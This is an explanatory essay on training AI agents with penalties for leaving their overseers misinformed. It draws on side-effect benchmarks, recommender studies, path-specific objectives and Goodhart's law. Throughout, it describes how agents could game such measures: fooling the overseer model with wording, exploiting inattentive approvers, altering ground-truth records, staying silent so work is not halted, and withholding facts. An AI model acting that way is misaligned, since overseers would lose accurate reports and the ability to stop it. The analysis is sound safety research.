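# Training AI agents on measures of their overseer's understanding, and how such measures can be gamed

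## What does it mean to measure an overseer's understanding?

An understanding penalty is a proposed addition to the training of AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals by taking actions such as editing files, sending email or operating machinery. During training, a second program predicts what the agent's supervisor would come to believe about the agent's work, and the training procedure lowers the agent's score when those beliefs are wrong. The penalty is meant to teach agents to keep their supervisors accurately informed, but agents can also learn other ways to lower it.

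### Overseers and rewards

An overseer is the person or group who checks an agent's work and can correct or stop it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. In everyday use, much of this oversight consists of approving or rejecting what an agent proposes, such as a command that a coding agent wants to run. Few users read every file the agent touched, so they depend heavily on what it shows and tells them.

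Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and a formula or a human rater assigns a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely, but it does nothing to protect anything the reward leaves out.

When an agent's reward comes from human approval, its training depends on the overseer's attention, which declines with use. Mitchell and colleagues write that the human rater "can become the exploitable part of the reward channel." An agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than a person can review them, and it keeps asking for permission until the user approves without reading. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers who supervise coding agents already take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it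 will do. A tired overseer approves a doubtful plan because the explanation reads fluently, when an alert one might have withheld approval. If the developer then counts that approval as a success and trains on it, the agent drifts towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. The next overseer then has even less to examine, which reinforces the problem.

This position paper presents the loop as a potential one. Studies of automation, developers and flattering chatbots support the separate links, but the paper reports no experiment that tests the whole loop. The argument still gives a reason to reward something other than approval, because an overseer who approves without looking gives the agent full reward but would do badly on a quiz about what the agent did.

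### Why side-effect tests miss beliefs

A side effect is a change the agent causes that its stated goal neither required nor prohibited. The standard example is a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, because nobody told it to avoid the vase. An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an agent changes the world, so that the designer can subtract the score from the reward. It needs a baseline, often how the world would be if the agent had done nothing, and a way to measure distance from that baseline.

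The standard tests in this field score the state of objects rather than an overseer's understanding. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grid worlds, including one where a box blocks the agent's shortest path to a goal. The agent's visible reward is 50 for reaching the goal, minus 1 per step. A hidden score also subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall, or 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can never get it out. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that pushing the box straight down into the corner earns 45 on the visible reward and 35 on the hidden score, while the detour that pushes it sideways earns 43 on both. An agent that follows the visible reward therefore traps the box to gain two points. Another world in the suite includes a supervisor, but it is only a coin flip that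 determines whether stepping on a certain tile brings a punishment, so it has no beliefs for the agent to get right or wrong.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses a larger board, where patterns of cells grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns points for building some patterns and clearing others. The side-effect score measures how far the neutral green patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) scores agents similarly. An agent that never disturbs a green cell gets a perfect score of zero, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

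Newer tests for language-model agents work on the same principle. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the gridworlds to text. On the box puzzle, GPT-5-mini averaged 41.2 on the visible reward and 34.8 on the hidden score, a gap that comes entirely from where the box ended up. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives agents 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and 15.2% of runs included a change that the user had not authorised. Its checker replays the agent's actions and ignores the agent's account of them, so an agent that cancels a whole series of meetings instead of one gets the same score whether or not it admits doing so.

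*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of belief. The frontier coding agents it tested completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without also causing the harm being tested for. Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which weaker agents had already caused harm, so these figures don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. In one task, the agent merges two files as the user asked, then empties the second file to avoid merging them twice. Chen and colleagues warn that visible success may reassure users, so the damage goes unnoticed. But their tests check the files at the end of the run, not whether the user knows that the second file is empty.

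An agent could pass all of these tests and still leave people misinformed. It might say something false without changing anything else, or do exactly what the user asked and then write a summary that omits the part the user would have objected to. It might also stay silent while something else changes. Researchers call such effects epistemic side effects, which Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) define in *Epistemic Side Effects* as side effects on the knowledge or beliefs of others.

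### The penalty

An understanding penalty puts a price on wrong beliefs directly. If $R$ is the task reward, the agent trains on

$$R - \lambda \, S(b, y)$$

where $y$ is the ground truth, meaning the record of facts about the matter in question, and $b$ is what the overseer believes about it. During training $b$ comes from the overseer model, the program that stands in for the overseer and receives whatever the overseer would see. A procedure called the belief read-out turns the state of that program into something scoreable, most simply by putting test questions to it and recording the probability it gives each answer. $S$ is a scoring rule, a function that takes a forecast and the true answer and returns a number, here a larger one for a worse forecast. The designer picks $\lambda$ (lambda), which sets how much task reward a unit of error costs.

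A common choice for $S$ is the log-loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the truth. The loss is 0 for complete confidence in the truth, 0.69 for even odds, and 4.61 for a probability of 1 in 100. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes log-loss as perhaps the most familiar example of a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

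This matters when the agent is unsure. Suppose a pump has a 70% chance of failing this week. An overseer who puts the chance at 70% has an expected log-loss of 0.61, and one who puts it at 90% has an expected log-loss of 0.76, so the agent gains nothing by making the overseer more confident than the evidence supports. Plain distance between belief and outcome lacks this property. The expected distance for the same pump is 0.42 at a belief of 70% and 0.30 at full certainty, so an agent penalized by distance would do better to hide its doubts.

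The understanding penalty compares the overseer's belief with the world as it is, while an impact measure compares the world as it is with the world as it would have been. An agent can therefore incur the understanding penalty without having caused anything, because the overseer is wrong about something the agent could have reported.

An agent could exploit three parts of the formula. The overseer model is a program, and the agent may find wording that changes the beliefs it predicts without informing any real person. The read-out covers only the questions the designer thought to ask, so the agent can improve those answers and leave the overseer ignorant of the rest. The ground truth comes from a record or sensor, and an agent with access to it may be able to alter it so that a false belief counts as true.

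### An open valve

In an invented example, an agent runs the overnight schedule at a water plant where a drain valve is open. The overseer, relying on yesterday's log, assigns a probability of only 0.1 to the valve being open. The penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$. The agent then tells the overseer that the valve is open and attaches the sensor reading. The overseer's probability rises to 0.95, rather than 1, because sensors can stick, and the penalty falls to $-\ln 0.95 = 0.05$.

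Here the penalty works as intended, because the agent lowered it by telling the overseer something true that the overseer needed to know. The agent never touched the valve, so a test of physical side effects would give it a perfect score whether or not it sent the message.

Whether the agent sends the message depends on $\lambda$ and on how much time the message takes to write. In this example, finishing the schedule is worth 10 points, writing the message uses up time worth 1 point, and $\lambda$ is 1.

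| What happens | Task reward | Probability given to the truth | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent says nothing and finishes | 10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 7.70 |
| The agent reports the valve and finishes | 9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 8.95 |
| The agent reports the valve and the overseer halts the job | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

If the overseer lets the work go on, reporting scores 1.25 points more than silence. If the overseer does its job by reading the message and stopping the work, the agent loses the whole task reward and would have scored far better by staying silent. For reporting to score higher in that case, the designer would have to raise $\lambda$ above about 4.4, which is the 10 points at stake divided by the 2.25 that the message saves. But a larger $\lambda$ also increases the reward for every dishonest way of lowering the penalty.

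### How close the experiments come

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains an agent with an overseer on exactly this penalty. The evidence comes from related work on side-effect penalties, recommender systems, tutors trained on simulated students, machine-written explanations, and models trained on human feedback. Two experiments on language models use most of the same formula.

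*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained the model Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that help a reader answer related questions. A simulated reader takes in the paragraph and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The main term of the reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true answer (negative log loss), and there is no separate task reward. The model learned to attach confidence levels to its claims, such as 75% for the claim that a racing engineer had been a chief designer for certain teams. Human readers then answered questions using the paragraphs, after being told to ignore what they already knew. Their stated confidence matched their accuracy better than that of people who read paragraphs from a model trained only to be factual, and their answers were at least about as accurate. This is good evidence that a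 model can learn to score well by honestly informing its reader, at least for trivia questions and a reader with nothing at stake.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) simulates a house sale in which a language model plays the seller and knows five facts about the house, such as whether it has a garage. Another model reports what the buyer believes, and the score is the distance between those beliefs and the facts after the conversation, minus the distance before it. The seller knows every fact for certain, so the weakness of plain distance does little harm here. A seller trained to lower this score reached 0.11 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Its average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though both figures varied widely between conversations.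 The study used the same measure for training and evaluation, so the lower score alone doesn't show whether the buyer was better informed or the seller had learned to game the model that reports the buyer's beliefs. For that reason, the human readers in the experiment by Band and colleagues are a stronger check.

None of these settings is oversight. A student does not supervise the tutor, and a reader of explanations cannot stop the system that wrote them, so the incentives are different. A tutor's job is to make the student understand, so the task reward and the penalty encourage the same behavior. An overseer may use what they learn to halt the agent, as in the last row of the table, and then the agent loses its reward because the overseer's belief is accurate. The house sale is closer to oversight, because a buyer who learns that the house is small may decide not to view it, but the buyer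 still has no power over what the seller does next.

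## Has anyone rewarded an agent for leaving people's beliefs or preferences intact?

Researchers have done this, but only in simulations. Klassen and colleagues, who introduced the idea of epistemic side effects, trained a kitchen robot to avoid misinforming a simulated person when the misinformation would leave that person worse off. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender system, which picks items for a feed, to avoid reshaping the tastes of simulated users. A rival approach removes whatever the agent could gain by influencing people, rather than rewarding it for what they believe or want.

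### What can go wrong with a belief

An agent can cause a false belief by saying something untrue or by doing something that onlookers misread. It can also make a true belief false by changing the world when nobody is watching. Klassen and colleagues give the example of someone who secretly eats the chocolate cake in the fridge while you still believe it's there and plan to have it after dinner.

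An agent can also cause ignorance, for instance by moving things to places nobody knows about. Giving someone a true belief can also harm them. In another of their examples, Bob wrongly believes that the mall is closed and that it would be safe to visit if it were open. There is a pandemic, and when his virtual assistant truthfully tells him that the mall is open, he goes and gets infected.

If an understanding penalty used a single test question about opening hours, it would reward the assistant for telling Bob the answer. Klassen and colleagues instead judge a side effect by what happens to Bob afterwards.

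### Counting the person's losses

In their setup, the robot finishes its task before the person starts theirs. The person has a reward of their own and sees only part of what is going on. The robot trains on its ordinary reward until its last step, which also pays for how well the person can expect to do from there. Leaving out a discount factor that they set to 1, the last step pays

$$\alpha_1 \, r + \alpha_2 \, \mathbb{E}_{V \sim P}\left[V(h, s)\right]$$

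where $r$ is the robot's ordinary reward for that step, $s$ is the state in which it leaves the kitchen, and $h$ is everything the person has observed. $V(h, s)$ is the total reward the person can expect to collect from then on. The robot doesn't know what the person is after, so the formula averages over a probability distribution $P$ of possible versions of $V$. The designer picks the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$.

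Beliefs enter the formula through the history $h$. If the robot moves the plates, the kitchen ends up the same whether or not the person was watching. But a person who watched goes straight to the new cupboard, and one who didn't goes to the old cupboard first and wastes several steps. A value that depended on $s$ alone would be the same in both cases.

The test kitchen has an oven, a fridge and two cupboards. The utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs the utensils and dishes to cook a meal, and may leave them in either cupboard afterwards. The person can't see into closed cupboards or watch the robot work, and every action carries a one-point penalty. Klassen and colleagues compared their method with a robot that had only its own reward, and with one that had the extra term but assumed the person could see everything. The figures are the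 extra points the person lost because of the robot's behaviour.

| Test | What the person faces | Extra term | Own reward only | Extra term, assuming the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Needs the dishes | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| B | Needs the utensils | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | Needs the dishes, checks only one cupboard | 0 | Cannot finish | 0 |
| D | Wet floor, with a warning sign in the robot's path | 0 | −10 | −10 |
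| E | Expired food in a cupboard the robot may leave open | 0 | −8 | −8 |

In the first three tests, the robot with the extra term returns everything to its original place, which loses it 4 points. The robot with only its own reward leaves everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. The one that assumes an all-seeing person leaves everything in the right-hand cupboard, which would be more convenient for someone who knew the things were there. In test D, the robot with the extra term loses 2 points by walking around the sign. The other two knock it over, and the person slips.

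The good behaviour depends on the weights, which Klassen and colleagues set to 1 for the robot's reward and 4.01 for the person's. The robot treats the person as equally likely to need dishes or utensils, so with the quick option the person loses 7 points half the time, or 3.5 on average. The robot loses 4 points by tidying up. With equal weights, the quick option would score half a point better, and the robot would leave the dishes in the wrong place. Choosing $\lambda$ in the understanding penalty raises the same difficulty.

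Test C is encouraging because the person gives up sooner than any of the people the robot had planned for, and the robot still causes no loss. But putting things back works for anyone who expects to find them there. An agent that has rewritten a hundred files usually can't solve the problem that way, because its user asked for the change. Klassen and colleagues also wrote the person's possible strategies by hand, so the tests don't show whether a robot could learn them.

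Test E is more troubling for oversight. A person who sees the food but not its expiry date loses 3 points getting it and another 5 by falling ill. The robot closes the cupboard door, which protects the person by keeping them ignorant. An agent trained this way is rewarded for withholding facts whenever its model of the person predicts that they would handle those facts badly. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith had already warned in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022) that systems trying to guide people's mental states could become oppressive, like a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting its readers.

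The formula has no term for beliefs. Beliefs matter only through what the person does next, so the agent is not penalized for a person's false belief unless it lowers that person's reward. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the method has trouble with tasks whose only purpose is to find something out, which include much of oversight. In the earlier example of the open drain valve, an agent trained this way would have a reason to report the valve only if the simulated overseer stood to lose reward by not knowing about it, and someone would have to put a number on that loss.

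### Rewarding accurate beliefs directly

The same group later built a system that does represent beliefs. In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith used a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions given exact rules for what each action does. The planner has a goal to reach, and it also earns a point for each belief of a certain type that its plan brings about, such as a character correctly believing a given fact. In their largest puzzle, eight characters each have a secret, and they can move around and make announcements, true or false. The planner found a plan of 7 actions when it had only the goal to reach, and one of 32 actions when it also earned points for correct beliefs. The longer plan produced 60 correct beliefs out of a possible 64.

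When the planner instead earned points for false beliefs, it found a 27-action plan that created 52 of them. *Playing Along* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a language model to protect sensitive information by misleading an attacker. The model earns one reward if the attacker learns no new true fact, and another for correctly estimating what the attacker already knew. The purpose is defensive, but the training rewards skill at leading someone to a plausible wrong conclusion without losing their trust.

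The planner also has advantages that a designer of an understanding penalty would lack. It knows exactly how its listeners form beliefs, because in this puzzle they accept any announcement that doesn't contradict what they already think. "Correct" here means in agreement with the planner's own beliefs, so if the planner is wrong about a fact, it earns points for spreading the error. An understanding penalty therefore needs a separate record of the truth.

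The house-sale experiment described earlier is closer to practice, because its listener is a language model. Abdulhai and colleagues checked their measure of the buyer's false beliefs by asking 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 conversations were. The ratings correlated at 0.79 with that measure and at 0.74 with a measure of how much the buyer's beliefs moved in any direction. The gap is small, but the second measure penalizes the seller even when the buyer learns something true, such as that the house has a garage.

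Instructing models to be truthful lowered the measure from 0.48 to 0.33 for one model but raised it from 0.67 to 0.75 for another, which gave some reason to try training. However, the facts about the house were the same in every conversation, so the trained seller may have learned to recite five answers about one house rather than to keep buyers informed in general.

### Intact compared with what?

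Any measure of influence needs a baseline to compare the person with. The person's earlier beliefs are the wrong baseline once the agent has changed the world, even though keeping them unchanged is the most literal reading of "intact". Suppose the agent at the water plant opens the drain valve itself and says nothing. The overseer had sensibly given a probability of 0.1 that the valve was open, and still does afterwards. A penalty on changed beliefs would be zero, although the log-loss is 2.30. If the agent tells the overseer, the probability jumps to 0.95 and the penalty on changed beliefs is as large as it ever gets in this example. Klassen and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work on robots that earned reward for keeping a human's beliefs stable.

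They suggest using the starting point as a cap instead. The robot would get credit for the person's prospects only up to their starting level. This stops it from spending effort on help nobody asked for, but it still loses reward for doing harm. If the overseer starts out mistaken, though, such a cap removes the reward for correcting the mistake. Abdulhai and colleagues also use the starting point, but they subtract the buyer's initial error, which is the same whatever the seller says, so the subtraction doesn't change which behaviour scores best.

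The facts, then, are usually the better standard for beliefs. Preferences are harder because there is no record of what someone ought to like, so Carroll and colleagues had to choose a baseline without one.

### Recommenders and the drift of tastes

A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over the long run can get more clicks by making its users easier to please. To predict this effect before a recommender is deployed, Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on logs of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, and a fixed formula uses them to predict the user's next choice. The researchers then feed the predicted choices back into the network to simulate how preferences would change under the new recommender.

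They then list some "safe shifts", changes in taste that they are willing to trust. One is no change at all, which they call very crude, since people's tastes change anyway and nobody wants a system that freezes them. The other is the drift they would expect if the recommender showed items at random. It stands in for an ideal they can't measure, a user who could see all the content and choose freely. The penalty applies when users enjoy what they pick much more than they would have with their "safe" tastes. Because the list is incomplete, the penalty will also apply to some harmless or welcome changes.

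In the experiment, a user's taste is a direction on a circle, and all the simulated users start near 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made users choose more predictably around 270 degrees, so that a recommender could get more clicks by moving them there. With random recommendations, users drifted the other way. A recommender trained for long-run engagement moved them towards 270 degrees, and one trained only on the immediate reward did the same, but less strongly.

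Carroll and colleagues score each recommender by adding up the engagement with its chosen items as judged by three sets of tastes: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have had under random recommendations. The long-run recommender scored 6.33 when trained without the penalty and 16.05 when trained with it, while the short-sighted one scored 9.69. The penalised recommender was trained on this sum, so its top score shows that the training worked, but not that the sum is a good measure of users' interests. A plot of users' tastes is better evidence, and it shows that with the penalty they stayed closer to where they would have drifted anyway. The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

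The recommenders behind those figures trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would more likely train against the learned model of its users, and the results of doing so were less consistent. For a penalised recommender trained that way, the model estimated a score of 15.15, against a true 15.52. For an unpenalised one it estimated 7.17, more than double the true 3.36. Nearly all of that error came from the baseline, which measures engagement by the tastes users would have had under random recommendations. The model estimated this at 1.48 when it was really −1.83, though it predicted current engagement well (6.49, against a true 6.40). The baseline is the hardest part to learn from logs, because they never record what the same user would have wanted under a different recommender. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly.

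These results are weak evidence about how the method would hold up under strong optimisation against real people. The simulated users follow a formula, and the learning method was given the part of that formula that turns tastes into choices. In half of the logs, the recommender showed a random mix 80% of the time, so the network had seen plenty of data close to the baseline. The recommender could choose among only six actions, for ten steps, and training took less than half an hour on a laptop, so it had little opportunity to find odd inputs that would fool the user model. An agent that writes messages to an overseer can choose among practically endless wordings. And with real people, nobody can look up the true tastes to check whether the penalty still tracks them. Carroll and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the results would carry over to real users.

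A lack of data would also be a problem for oversight. A video site logs millions of choices, but few organisations record what their overseers believed while supervising an agent. To learn how overseers respond to misleading reports, someone would have to give such reports to a number of them.

### Removing the incentive instead

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start from the difficulty of saying what people should believe or want. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, and suggest a person's political beliefs as a possible example. They remove the benefit to the agent of controlling the delicate part, rather than rewarding the agent for getting that part right.

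An agent can have an incentive to control something if its action affects that thing, and that thing in turn affects its reward. A path-specific objective cuts this route. If $U(a, Z)$ is the reward for action $a$ when the delicate part of the world is in state $Z$, ordinary training uses $U(a, Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ is the state that the action brings about. The path-specific version uses

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

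where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the state that would have come about under a default action $\bar a$. The agent can still affect the delicate part, but doing so no longer changes its reward.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent fetching an ice cream. The long way round earns 1 point because the ice cream mostly melts, and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. For the path-specific agent, training calculates the reward for the short way as if the person were still standing there, which makes it 0, so the agent goes the long way. Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent act at random 10% of the time. When it accidentally pushed the person in, it took the short way and collected the 10 points. They present this as useful flexibility, since the agent adapts to changes it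 didn't seek. This flexibility is less attractive when applied to beliefs, because an agent that happened to find its overseer mistaken would benefit from the mistake.

To set the default, Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy the designer trusts, using a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, or holding that part at its present value. These defaults resemble the baselines of Carroll and colleagues, whose recommender lost reward when it moved users away from the baseline. But Farquhar and colleagues' method doesn't penalize an agent for moving users away from the default.

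For this reason, the method is safe only if influence without intent is harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. Their own recommender test violates this condition. The simulated users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, so an accurate recommender changed their preferences just by showing them more of what they already liked. Path-specific training slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

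Short-sighted training has the same weakness. It removes the incentive to change a user today to get clicks next week, but the short-sighted recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained still shifted its users' tastes. Judged by users' initial tastes, engagement with the items they chose was 1.99 under this recommender, −0.08 under the long-run one and 6.21 under the penalised one. Short-sighted training might not even remove the incentive to mislead an overseer, because a misleading summary can win approval within the same step.

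In the water-plant example, an agent under ordinary training lost all 10 points of task reward if it reported the valve and the overseer then halted the job. A path-specific objective would calculate the task reward as if the overseer had never heard about the valve, so the agent would earn 9 points if it reported the valve and 10 if it stayed silent. It would then have little to gain by hiding the valve, but it still wouldn't report it, because sending the message takes time and adds nothing to the reward.

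A designer could combine the two approaches by removing the effect of the overseer's beliefs on the task reward while keeping the understanding penalty. With $\lambda$ at 1, reporting would then score 8.95 and silence 7.70 even when the overseer halts the job, whereas under ordinary training $\lambda$ had to exceed 4.4 for reporting to score higher. None of the experiments above tests this combination. It would require simulating how the work would have gone if the overseer had stayed uninformed, and Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone generally aren't enough to estimate this once an agent acts over several steps. The penalty would also restore the agent's incentive to influence the overseer model, whether by informing it or by fooling it.

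## Why would optimising the measure make it less accurate?

An overseer model can predict real people's beliefs well in tests and still predict them badly once an agent trains against it. The tests use the kind of reports that agents ordinarily write, whereas training favours reports that score well. A report can score well because it informs people or because the model overestimates how well people would understand it. The model will therefore overestimate people's understanding more often on the reports that training favours than it did on the test reports.

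This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when used for control. Plenty of measures stay useful as targets, so the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is too strong if taken literally. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal, can diverge from that goal.

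### Four mechanisms

The mildest form is regressional. If a proxy equals the goal plus random noise, choosing the high scorers partly means choosing those that scored high by chance. For example, an overseer model might slightly overrate reports with numbered lists, for reasons unrelated to how well they inform people. Training would lead the agent to use more numbered lists, and real overseers would understand somewhat less than the score implied. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this.

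In the extremal case, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but fails outside it. Suppose the designers fitted their overseer model to reports of one to five pages, and people learned more from the longer ones. An agent that trains against the model may end up writing eighty pages. A real overseer would stop reading on page six, but the model processes all eighty pages and predicts that the overseer will be well informed.

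Causal failures happen when someone acts on the measure directly. A teacher who changes the grades raises the scores without teaching anyone anything. Overseers' understanding of an agent's work usually enables them to answer questions about it. But if the agent guesses the test questions and prints the answers at the top of its report, overseers can answer correctly without understanding the work, so their answers are no longer evidence of understanding.

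The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with goals of its own. The usual example, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. In the water-plant example, the agent earns its task reward only if the overseer lets the job finish, so it earns the most with a message that leads the overseer model to answer correctly but gives no one a reason to stop the work. The agent doesn't need to plan this, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earned more reward.

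### Picking the best of a hundred

Noise alone makes a measure less accurate without making it harmful, as a constructed example shows. A developer trains 100 policies, where a policy is an agent's complete way of behaving, and keeps the one with the highest score for simulated understanding. The score is

$$M = U + E$$

where $U$ is how well a real overseer would understand the agent's work and $E$ is the overseer model's error. Let $U$ and $E$ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1.

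The score $M$ then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 100 independent normal draws is on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected score is $\sqrt{2} \times 2.508 \approx 3.55$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that the share of a high score that reflects the truth is $\mathrm{Var}(U) / (\mathrm{Var}(U) + \mathrm{Var}(E))$. Here that share is one half, so the expected $U$ of the highest-scoring draw is only about 1.77.

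A developer who took the 3.55 at face value would think the overseer understood twice as well as they did. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because anyone who knows the two variances can correct for it. Here that means halving the score, which gives the right estimate but doesn't change which policy scores highest.

Selection still helps, since a policy picked at random has an expected $U$ of 0. But the measure is less accurate among the high-scoring policies that selection favours. The correlation between $M$ and $U$ is 0.71 across all policies and about 0.30 among the top 1% by score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign, meaning that as selection gets stricter, the correlation falls towards zero but the value of the goal keeps rising.

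A single flaw in the overseer model changes the outcome. Suppose that, on average, one policy in 1,000 misleads the model enough to outscore every ordinary policy, but its real overseer understands very little ($U = -2$). The chance that at least one of $n$ candidates is misleading, and therefore wins, is $1 - 0.999^n$.

| Candidates | Winner's expected $U$ without misleading policies | Chance that a misleading policy wins | Winner's expected $U$ with misleading policies |
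|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63.2% | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | above 99.9% | −2.00 |

The overseer model is equally flawed in every row, and only the number of candidates searched differs. A developer who tested the measure on 100 candidates would have about a 90% chance of not encountering the problem.

### Errors with heavy tails

The misleading policy is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error. An error distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases.

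Suppose a policy scores $M = 10$. With normal errors, an even split ($U = 5$, $E = 5$) is about 70 billion times as likely as an average policy with an enormous error ($U = 0$, $E = 10$), because two rather unusual values are much more likely together than one extreme value. If the errors instead follow the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the average policy with the enormous error is about 20,000 times as likely as the even split. The highest scores then carry almost no information about $U$.

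Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are independent of $U$ and have a much heavier tail than $U$, the expected $U$ of policies scoring above a threshold falls back to the average of all policies as the threshold rises, so selecting for higher scores eventually stops improving $U$. If the errors are still independent but their tail is light enough, expected $U$ grows without limit, provided $U$ itself has no upper limit.

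Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, programs trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. An agent can train against a reward model in the same way as against an overseer model, although the latter predicts beliefs rather than approval. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found only modest gains. This is reassuring about those two models, but the good result for light tails also requires the error to be unrelated to true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this condition.

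Even normally distributed errors can do damage if they aren't independent of an answer's true quality. In *Whether or Where?* (2026), Gui, Shao and colleagues consider a proxy whose errors vary most for the worst answers. The highest scores then go mostly to bad answers that the proxy happened to overrate, and selecting strongly for high scores does worse than picking at random. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy's ranking accuracy was still 83%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. An overseer model could easily have errors of this kind, because its designers would have plenty of data on how people respond to clear reports and little on strange and confusing ones. It would probably make its largest errors on the reports that inform people least.

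### How hard is the search?

Picking the highest scorer from $n$ candidates is called best-of-$n$ selection. In the example, the candidates were whole policies, but developers more often choose among single answers from a language model, without retraining it.

Researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimisation has moved a system from its starting policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the new policy's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

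For best-of-$n$ the calculation is short. Rank all possible outputs by proxy score, and let $u$ be the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that score lower than a given one. The winner has rank $u$ only if the other $n-1$ candidates all fall below it, so selection multiplies that output's probability by $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm gives

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

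This is exact if no two outputs tie. In general it is an upper bound, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

The distance grows slowly, from 3.6 nats for 100 candidates to 8.2 for 10,000. OpenAI reported that, with GPT-3-era models, reinforcement learning could typically go about 10 nats on tasks such as summarisation before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-$n$ would need about 60,000 candidates to get that far, so it usually optimises the measure only lightly.

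Capping the distance doesn't guarantee safety. A policy that always behaves in a way the starting policy chose once in 1,000 times is only $-\log 0.001 = 6.9$ nats away. That is within the range OpenAI described and enough to make the misleading policy in the example win every time. As Wahi argues, a small move can concentrate on a flaw close to the start, while a long one may go in directions where the proxy stays accurate.

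### Rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this effect. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised against the proxies and checked the results against the large model. The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the true reward:

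$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the speed of the early gains and $\beta$ sets the strength of the later decline. Both take separate values for best-of-$n$ and for reinforcement learning (RL). The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they tolerated more optimisation.

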